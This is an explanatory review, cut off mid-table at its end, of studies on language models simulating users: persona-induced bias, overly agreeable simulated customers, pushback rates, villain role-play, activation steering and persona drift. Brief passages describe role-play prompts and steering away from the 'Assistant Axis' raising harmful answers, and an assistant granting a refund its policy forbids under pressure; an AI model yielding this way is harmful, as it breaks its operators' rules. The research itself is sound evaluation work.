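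That difference is an average over five models, and it was large in three and close to zero or slightly negative in the other two. The models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, so misunderstanding the funds doesn't explain it. Averaging over both colour arrangements didn't fully solve the problem. In four models, the averaged effect was less than 90% of the effect measured without colours.

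To find the cause of the unwanted shifts, Ren and colleagues blocked parts of the models' attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier text. The risk description might affect the sentence about colour while the model reads the persona, or the model might go back to the risk description when it compares the options. Blocking attention from the options and the final instruction to the risk description reduced the shifts by 72% to 88%, while blocking it from the colour sentence didn't reliably reduce them.

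The models use the same connection to answer questions about risk. Attention heads are the components that carry out these lookups. Blocking a fifth of the relevant heads reduced the average unwanted shift from 33 to 10 percentage points, but also halved the response to risk questions. Blocking all of them left only 3% of that response.

A stated colour preference avoids this conflict by pushing the model so strongly towards one option that risk appetite can hardly change the choice. But the simulated user is then no longer neutral, and the added preference can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In Qwen3 32B, preferences for muted colours or quiet products weakened the response to risk questions by 18%.

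### Personality profiles that change demographics

Developers sometimes give a model only a personality profile and let it invent the rest of the person. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 826 completed copies of the EPQR-A, a 24-item yes-or-no questionnaire. GPT-4o filled them in, so the profiles were themselves simulated. The questionnaire scores extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and the tendency to give self-flattering answers, each from 0 to 6. Psychoticism here is a personality trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, not a diagnosis.

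Five models turned each set of questionnaire answers into a biography with an age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, political outlook and location. The personas then took the same questionnaire, and their scores were fairly close to the originals. For example, GPT-4o's personas averaged 3.06 for neuroticism, compared with 3.08 in the original profiles. Some of this agreement reflects copying, because the biographies often paraphrased the questions.

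The researchers then changed the answers so that every profile had the maximum psychoticism score, and left the other scales alone.

| Model | Non-binary, original profiles | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism | LGBTQ+, original profiles | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism | Psychoticism on retest (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 89% | 30% | 94% | 4.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 97% | 3% | 99% | 5.51 |
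| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 3% | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.75 |

Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism with being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models associate sexual and gender minorities with antisocial behaviour. The questionnaire's wording may explain part of the shift. It asks whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether it is better to follow society's rules, so a maximum score can also describe someone unconventional. GPT-4o used one such profile to create a non-binary freelance artist in Portland who is honest, calm and sceptical of marriage. But even if the models were responding to unconventionality, the resulting population's demographics would still be badly skewed.

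The shift was large only in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all five models are now old. Llama 3.2 3B made every persona a white heterosexual man in every condition. Amidei and colleagues also found that models softened the extreme trait (last column). A developer who asked GPT-4o for the most antisocial users would get personas less antisocial than she specified, nearly all of them LGBTQ+. If an assistant treated these personas differently from other users, she couldn't tell whether it was responding to their hostility or their identity.

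### One persona that becomes two people

What the assistant says can also change a simulated user. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses his exercise in technical detail and the other speaks more generally. In the training data, people who discuss exercise in technical detail are more likely to be athletes. The model may therefore continue the technical conversation as a serious athlete and the general one as someone less active, even though both began with the same persona prompt.

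Suppose athletes rate any coach 3 out of 5, while casual exercisers rate any coach 4. If the technical coach turns 80% of simulated users into athletes and the general coach turns only 20%, their average ratings will be 3.2 and 3.8. The general coach appears better by 0.6 points, even though neither group rates it higher.

In symbols, let $L$ be what the persona prompt states, $X$ everything about the person (including what the prompt leaves out), $A$ the coach and $Y$ the rating. The average rating for coach $a$ is

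$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a,L]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a,X,L]\,P(X\mid A=a,L)\,dX$$

In a randomised experiment with people, $P(X\mid A=a,L)$ is the same for both coaches because the coach can't change who was recruited, but in a simulation it can differ between them.

Lin and colleagues tested for this change by asking simulated users about characteristics that the experiment should not affect, such as race and citizenship. They asked after a leading statement in a political survey, and after an assistant had praised or criticised a book or film. The answers differed between conditions in most of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, although two small models changed very little when the topic was films. A difference doesn't always prove that the person has changed, because random variation produces some differences, and a leading statement might alter how a real person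 describes their politics, though not their race.

Adding details to the persona sometimes made the problem worse. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the differences in several models, while details directly related to the question usually reduced them. For the health coaches, such a detail would be how much the man exercises. The neutrality gap limits this remedy, because a prompt can keep a definite preference steady much better than indifference.

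### Groups that move apart while their members grow alike

Simulated people seem too different from one another in these experiments, but too similar when variety is measured. Both can be true, because the total variance in a population is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. In this invented example, half the customers are agreeable and half are disagreeable, and each is scored for politeness from 1 to 5.

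| | Average, disagreeable | Average, agreeable | Standard deviation within each group | Standard deviation overall | Share of variance between groups | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 20% | 1 |
| Simulated customers | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 94% | 8 |

The simulated groups are twice as far apart, yet the population as a whole varies slightly less, so a developer who checked only the overall standard deviation would probably be satisfied. The example's *d* of 8 is realistic for simulated users, since several models put high and low scorers on a trait more than six standard deviations apart.

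*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same pattern in survey simulations. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation in people and up to 67% in a model. This is compatible with the "average persona" that Wu and colleagues describe if a model produces a separate average for each political group.

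*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and simulated groups using open-ended word associations. Human answers varied widely within each group and overlapped between groups, while simulated answers were uniform within each group and far apart between groups. The prompt for this comparison contained little more than "You are a Republican", so the model had no other information to distinguish one Republican from another. After the experimenters added information about individuals' behaviour, the answers were still too alike, but answers from different groups were nearly as similar as answers from the same group. The extra detail therefore appears to have reduced the stereotyping without restoring the variety.

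### When exaggeration is useful

Exaggerated users are useful in stress tests, where a single failure is informative. If Dana sobs, threatens legal action and makes six demands at once, and the assistant grants a refund that company policy forbids, the developer has found a fault worth fixing that might have taken thousands of ordinary conversations to appear. The developer can also use an exaggerated Dana to check whether an assistant responds to anger at all before spending money on measuring the response precisely.

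An assistant that can handle exaggerated simulated users may still fail with milder ones, because ordinary users can cause different problems. When Zhu and colleagues gave simulated customers the writing styles of real chatbot users, one terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and it cancelled four instead of two. A theatrical customer who writes twice as much is less likely to expose that fault. Exaggeration may not produce more capable attackers either, since models tend to play villains as merely aggressive.

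A developer who tests assistants with exaggerated simulated users should label those transcripts and keep them out of any sample meant to represent ordinary customers. The developer also needs to simulate the customer with the same model whenever she compares assistants. If she switched from Llama 3 to GPT-4o between tests, the simulated customer Dana might calmly report that she was upset instead of sobbing, and the next assistant would face an easier test.

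## Are simulated users more agreeable than real ones, and why?

Researchers often find simulated users too agreeable. A simulated user whose persona prompt calls her blunt and quick to find fault may be thanking the assistant for its patience a few messages into the conversation. Being agreeable can mean writing politely, volunteering details, overlooking mistakes, giving high ratings, staying until the problem is solved or giving way in an argument, and a model can overdo some of these but not others. Models that play customers are mostly more cooperative than people, but some models are more combative than people in discussions where they know the facts.

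### People and models playing the same customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports the most direct comparison. In the study, 451 people recruited in the United States played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent throughout, so any systematic difference came from whoever played the customer.

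A single number, the User-Sim Index, averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these combines several simple measures, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

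$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. For the sixth, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and compared how often the agent succeeded with simulated and real customers at each level.

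| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Task outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |

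The first row compares groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest of the 31 models, with 76.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than GPT-4o but scored almost ten points lower.

Besides being less polite, people were much briefer. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They also gave less information at a time. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed only the name and the five-digit postcode. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it had unfortunately forgotten the order number. The simulated customer finished the task in three turns, while the human took eight.

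When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant answered "Wrong reservation" and had to repeat it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which booking was the right one and asked the agent for help. Across all tasks, GPT-4o suggested trying something else in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to blame the agent. These figures come from matching words and phrases in every message, not just those that followed a mistake, so they show that simulated customers complain less overall, but not how they respond to a particular error.

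The researchers also had GPT-5.1 fill in the participants' survey about the same conversations, although it had not been the customer in them. On a three-point scale, it rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. Its ratings were higher than people's mostly on questions about the customer's experience.

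Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the task instructions. A simulated customer that keeps losing track of the order can also make the agent fail, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean the customer is more realistic.

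Telling the simulator to be more difficult did not solve the problem. For 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on those tasks. The simulator expressed emotion less often, its expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

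The human standard has a weakness too. The participants were paid to pursue an assigned goal, and none of them was waiting for a real refund. They may have been calmer than a customer who has lost money, or quicker to get bored. They also had no reason to decide halfway through that they didn't want the product.

### Customers who can decide not to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 real conversations, instead of role-play, between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid.

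Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of which had ended in payment, and interrupted each at up to three points. A Claude model received the conversation so far and the parent's demographic profile, then wrote the parent's next message. A language model rated the real and simulated messages on the same scale of interest: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). Both messages followed the same conversation, so differences in the salesperson's behavior could not explain a difference in their ratings.

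Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did. The share of messages that suggested the parent was considering the purchase was 21.9% for real parents and 40.1% for simulated ones. One real parent wrote "Busy", where the simulated parent asked "How much?" The share showing a decision to buy was 4.3% for both. The difference in how many seemed to be considering the purchase was largest after a sales pitch, at 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones. An agent that learned from these simulated parents would overestimate how well pitching works.

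On average, simulated messages scored 0.40 points too high for parents who didn't buy and 0.09 too high for those who did. A DeepSeek model produced almost the same result. Chen then told the Claude simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This reduced the average error across both groups from +0.24 to −0.04, but the gap between the groups hardly changed, with scores now 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. Chen concludes that simulators can act uninterested, but that prompting can't make them do so for the right customers.

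The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the simulator had no way of knowing who would pay. Suppose a group of parents have had identical conversations so far. The half who will buy now reply at level 3, and the half who won't reply at level 1. A perfect simulation would also split its replies evenly between levels 3 and 1, averaging 2. Chen's method would then give an average error of +1 for non-buyers and −1 for buyers, although the simulated population is exactly right. The gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the simulator. The overall shift towards interest is better evidence, and one added instruction almost eliminated it.

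The experiment also did not test whether simulated customers stop replying, because every interruption came at a point where the real parent had written another message. Chen could still measure fading interest.

### When simulated users argue more than people

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested what happens when an assistant disagrees with its user. The study uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message. A language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, meaning that it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

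The stance gap measures whether a simulated user's pushback depends on the assistant's stance as much as a real user's does. With $P$ as the share of users who push back,

$$\Delta=P(\text{pushback}\mid\text{challenge})-P(\text{pushback}\mid\text{endorsement})$$

$$D=\Delta_{\text{simulated}}-\Delta_{\text{real}}$$

In the 1,777 conversations where both the real and the simulated user replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both, a difference of zero. The stance gap is the simulated difference minus the real one, 0 − 12.3 = −12.3 points, or −0.12 as a proportion. A simulator that pushed back ten points too often in both situations would have a stance gap of zero, because $D$ measures effect fidelity, which a constant excess does not change.

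GPT-6 Luna was thus more argumentative than people on average. Being contradicted didn't affect how often it argued, but whether the assistant was right did. The table shows the percentage of users who pushed back. A language model judged whether the assistant was right.

| Assistant's reply | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
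| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. The model corrected the error instead of defending the user's position, which matters for sycophancy tests that depend on the user holding firm.

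Other simulators reacted to the assistant's stance more like people did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a smaller sample of about 200 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had gaps of +0.05 and +0.08, but they pushed back after 50% and 43% of challenges, about twice as often as the real users. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the five simulators that pushed back less than people. So not all simulators are too agreeable, and a simulator can react to disagreement about as much as people do while still pushing back far too often.

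The size of GPT-6 Luna's gap is uncertain. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang's main analysis doesn't count these as pushback, but about half of a sample of them seemed to be insistence presented as clarification. Counting about half of them as pushback would shrink the gap to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them would remove it. A different judge model also found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. The tendency to dispute errors is better supported, because it remained when Huang counted claims of misunderstanding as disagreement.

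These results are compatible with the customer service ones. A simulated airline customer has little to correct, since only the agent can see the bookings, whereas WildChat users discuss subjects on which the model simulating them may have more knowledge than they do. The simulators also differ, and Huang's are mostly newer. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulated user who yields to a customer service agent will also yield when discussing a subject like physics.

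### Villains who lose their temper

Some tests need users who are selfish or deceitful, not just impatient. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of that year play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a description of the character and a scene to continue. Another language model then looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. If $D$ is the sum of these severities, $D_m$ the largest one and $T$ the number of times the character speaks, the score is

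$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

A character who speaks four times, with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

Moral paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models seem to have more trouble with self-interest than with the added malice of villains. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help.

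The villains remained unfriendly. Low agreeableness includes both quarrelling and exploiting people, and models appear to portray quarrelling more easily. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a rival, who is a careful strategist. Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult and threaten each other. Similarly, a developer who asks for a manipulative customer may get a rude one, who is easier for an assistant to recognise and refuse.

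Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains lost the most points. But heroes described as loyal lost slightly more points than villains described as cruel (3.43 and 3.33), which casts some doubt on this explanation, since no one trains models to be disloyal. Manipulative characters may instead have lost points because they are harder to write, as their words have to differ from their intentions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare versions of one model with different amounts of safety training.

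### Does post-training make simulated users agreeable?

Post-training is the most common explanation for excess agreement in general. It rewards a model for being helpful, polite and persistent. This produces the assistant default, and the model may keep those habits when it plays a user. Chen adds that training data contains very few examples of people losing interest, such as curt excuses or conversations that just stop.

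This is plausible, but the evidence from simulated users is indirect. The customer service, sales and villain experiments all tested finished models, so their evidence about the cause comes only from how those models behaved. Post-trained models do describe themselves as more agreeable than their base versions do, but self-descriptions often don't predict behaviour. A direct test would have the same model play the same customers before and after post-training.

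Part of the cooperation may also come from the instructions. Chen points out that τ-bench gives the simulated user a goal and tells it to end the conversation only when it has achieved that goal, so a model that never gives up is following its prompt. A general pull towards agreement also fits Huang's results poorly, since it would not make GPT-6 Luna dispute an assistant that had just endorsed its user's opinion. A pull towards being accurate and informative, which post-training also rewards, could explain that behaviour.

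Huang tested this idea by telling GPT-6 Luna to use only the knowledge shown by the user it was simulating and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference between its reactions to correct and incorrect replies shrank by about a quarter. It corrected the simulated user's position less often but still disputed mistaken challenges almost as much as before. Because the prompt also told the model what to react to, the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from the limit on knowledge.

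### The Assistant Axis

Some researchers have looked for the assistant default in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or part of a word). Averaging the activations over many answers gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two such points is a direction.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the models 240 questions in every role. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't adopted the role and averaged the activations for the rest. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters and wanderers at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character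 lay close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average across the roles it fully adopted.

They tested whether this direction affects behaviour by adding or subtracting multiples of $v$ while the models were writing, a technique called steering. When asked to be an economist and say where it came from, Qwen3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. These experiments show that the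 direction influences how fully a model takes on a role.

When Lu and colleagues applied the axis from a post-trained model to its base version, the base model more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants, and more often described itself as friendly, kind or helpful. This suggests that pretraining had already linked helpful professions with agreeable traits, and that post-training built on that link.

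The researchers also derived the axis from models that were answering users. In the multi-turn experiments, they had other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the users and measured only the assistant's activations. The results therefore don't show whether a model playing Dana sits near the assistant end of the axis.

### A direction for the user's role

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, addressed that question with Qwen 3.5 9B. They took 720 real conversations on varied topics and had the model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. For conversation $d$, let $h(d,\text{user})$ and $h(d,\text{assistant})$ be the activations at the start of the two reflections. The user role vector is their average difference over all $N$ conversations:

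$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\big(h(d,\text{user})-h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so most topic-related content cancels out. The result pointed away from most of 20 directions for assistant-like traits, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative, although the relationships were modest.

They then steered the model by replacing each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

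$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

so that an $\alpha$ of 0.3 adds a push 30% as long as the activation itself. The model had to write a request for a task such as assembling furniture, with no instruction to sound like a user. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. At the most responsive layer, the average rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 with it, and fell to 1.05 when they steered the opposite way. This is better evidence about simulated users than the Assistant Axis, because the intervention changed text that the model wrote for the user's side.

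Steering made the model sound more like a user without making it react like one. In another test, the model read real conversations turn by turn and predicted when the user would leave. Steering raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48% to 67%, but it picked the right turn in at most 5.9% of them. All the real conversations lasted eight turns, yet under the strongest steering the model often predicted that the user would leave after the first. In simulated maths tutoring, steering brought the student's writing style closer to real students', but exaggerated the behaviour in the student's profile by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real conversations. Jeong and colleagues warn that steering can also override differences between individual users. Steering every simulated customer in this way could make them all impatient instead of agreeable,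 with no more variety than before.

### Personas that fade during a conversation

A simulated user may begin in character and become more agreeable later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The proposed mechanism is attention decay, in which the persona prompt makes up less of the text as the conversation grows and has less influence on the next message. Sycophancy might also contribute, because a model that adapts to whatever was just said will gradually match a polite assistant's tone.

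Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed seven models playing eight fictional characters through more than 100 rounds of conversation. At ten points, they gave the models a Big Five interview and other tests. The characters' scores moved from their correct values towards those of the same model without a persona, so they were returning to the default rather than changing at random. Every conversation stayed well within the models' limits on text length, so the persona prompt was available to them throughout.

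The return was faster in conversations made up of practical requests, such as recipes and travel plans, than in those made up of questions about the character, so length can't be the only cause. Lu and colleagues similarly found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended much more on the latest user message than on its position a turn earlier. When Qwen3 32B was playing a broker of illegal stock tips, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. In both experiments, though, the model with the persona was answering questions. Because Dana asks them instead, the pull back toward the assistant may be weaker.

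A persona's self-ratings can miss the change. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played adults with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner. The study used ADHD because such personas differ from what is typical in training data, which should expose any pull towards average answers. The personas and three observer models rated the symptoms on matching questionnaires, scored from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of personas with the strongest symptoms stayed almost the same (28.2 and 28.4), while the observers' ratings of them fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Observer ratings of personas with moderate symptoms fell by 2.4 points. For the personas with the strongest symptoms, the drop was 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

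The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the character fewer chances to show symptoms, or the bland partner may have drawn out fewer of them, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge. A real person might also seem less distracted after a while. Without data from real people in the same conversations, we can't tell how much of the decline is unrealistic. Jeong and colleagues do report a matching change inside simulated users, whose activations pointed less strongly in the user's direction as conversations went on, but this correlation doesn't establish what weakened the persona.

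The clearest intervention on a persona prompt was accidental. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated why a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly began to refer to Paul as someone else. The cause was a software fault that sent the persona prompt only on the first turn. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the repetitive automated messages that the agent had been receiving, but these never caused the failure in 46 attempts when the persona prompt was present on every turn.

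When Fraile Navarro deliberately reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, most after only a few automated messages. Putting the prompt back restored the Paul persona in all ten sessions tested. Even without the prompt, the persona persisted in all 20 sessions where the agent had just talked with a person and the conversation had many references to the persona. So removing a persona prompt can return a model to its default, but such a conversation can delay this. The experiment used one model in the assistant's role, and it doesn't show attention decay, in which a prompt loses influence while it is still present.

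Some of the affected agents kept chatting normally and revealed that they were no longer Paul only when asked who they were. A simulated customer could fail in the same way, because Dana would still ask sensible questions about her parcel after reverting to the default. To catch this, the developer can check that her program sends the persona prompt on every turn, and compare Dana's last messages with her first.

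## Do richer personas, newer models or extra training help?

Dana's persona prompt is only four sentences long, so the model has to fill in almost everything about her, and it may fill in much the same details for every blunt, anxious customer. The developer could replace the prompt with a long interview with a real customer, switch to a newer model, or train a model on people's answers. Researchers have tried all three, and each can improve one kind of fidelity but sometimes worsens another.

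### Simulations built from long interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for richer personas. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and opinions with follow-up questions. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of attitudes, and the BFI. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they answered everything again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

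A language model then answered as each participant. Ahn and colleagues cite the best-known result from the study's first version, in which the simulations reproduced GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of prompt, none of which contained the answer to the question being predicted. In the table, Big Five errors are on a scale from 1 to 5, and errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

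| Information in the prompt | GSS answers matched | Average error, Big Five | Average error, games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *Most common or average answer for everyone* | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
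| *The same people two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

By the measure behind the 85% figure, the best simulation now scores 92% (72.8/79.5). But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so most of that 92% requires no knowledge of the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency a simulation closes. The combined prompt closes about two-thirds of this gap on the GSS and about half on the Big Five, a substantial gain in individual fidelity. A self-written paragraph, the closest equivalent to Dana's prompt, gains almost nothing.

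Some of the study's correlations make the simulations look more accurate than these errors do. For the Big Five, the correlation between simulations and people is 0.73 with demographics alone and 0.86 with the combined prompt. These correlations appear to be calculated across the five traits within each person. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a simulation that gave everyone the same average profile would correlate well with nearly all of them. That would explain how demographic prompts could reach 0.73 with errors as large as those from predicting the average.

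Richer prompts also made the simulated population as a whole more like the human one. The standard deviation of GSS answers rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%, and political ideology predicted other attitudes less strongly, though still more strongly than in people. The simulations still exaggerated the effects in the five experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9 with the combined prompt, compared with 8.2 with demographic prompts.

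In the economic games, no prompt predicted people's choices clearly better than the average choice did, because the simulated players stuck too closely to the options that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The same may be true of customers deciding whether to accept a refund.

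A developer may not need a two-hour interview with each person. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy on the GSS only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the full transcripts to bullet points lowered it to 68.7%, so hardly any of the benefit came from how people phrased their answers.

### Does a longer profile make a population more realistic?

Real interviews are expensive, and most developers rely on model-written profiles. Bai and colleagues claim that these can work too if they contain enough detail. They describe a "scaling law" in which simulated personalities get steadily closer to human ones as profiles become more detailed and realistic. They had DeepSeek-V3 complete a 120-item Big Five inventory as 600 personas in each condition. They then averaged the scores for each age group and measured the distance from the corresponding human averages, where 0 would be a perfect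 match.

Profiles that the model expanded from census data gave a distance of 70.25. Telling the model not to appear perfect or overly positive reduced this to 63.45. When the model wrote each profile as a novelist would, in at least 2,000 words, the distance fell to 51.21. Profiles of literary characters, taken from the database Wikidata, reduced it to 23.75.

These steps change more than the amount of detail. The second adds no detail, and the last replaces invented members of the public with characters the model may know from its training text. Not every trait improved steadily, either. For extraversion, the distance rose from 21 to 24 and then 31 before falling to 14. The human benchmark also consists of averages for each age group, so the simulated 40-year-olds could all be identical and still match it.

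A second experiment by Bai and colleagues isolates the effect of detail better. They took five profiles, removed some of the content from each, and gave both versions the inventory 300 times. For all five, scores varied less between runs with the fuller profile. Two of the personas were nearly impossible to tell apart by their scores with the short profiles but easy to distinguish with the full ones. Detail can therefore reduce the noise that makes Dana calm in one run and angry in the next, but this doesn't show that the more consistent Dana resembles a real customer.

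*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) offers a different argument for detailed personas. It used personality scores from 290 people who had completed the HEXACO, an inventory of six traits that overlaps with the Big Five. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then answered a life-story interview as that person, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the traits from the interview alone. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.75 on average, about 85% of the correlation between people's own scores when they take the test twice.

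Wigler and colleagues suggest that the gap Han and colleagues found between self-reported personality and behaviour may come from prompts that were too short. Their own experiment can't settle this, because the description already contained the person's questionnaire answers. It shows that a personality profile is preserved when it is turned into a long story, which matters for a developer who wants Dana's traits to be visible in her messages, but not that the model can work out how the person would react to something new.

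A correlation of 0.75 may be too high. Wigler and colleagues list earlier studies that estimated personality from real people's writing and interviews, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53. They caution that the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference would be expected if simulated people reveal their traits more openly than real people do.

### Why predicting the average beats the model

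To measure how much a simulation captures about an individual, researchers have to separate that from good guesses about people in general. Ahn and colleagues do this by splitting each answer into parts. The table shows invented answers from one real person, Ana, on a 0–100 scale.

| | "I complain when a parcel is late" | "I trust a company's apology" |
|---|---|---|
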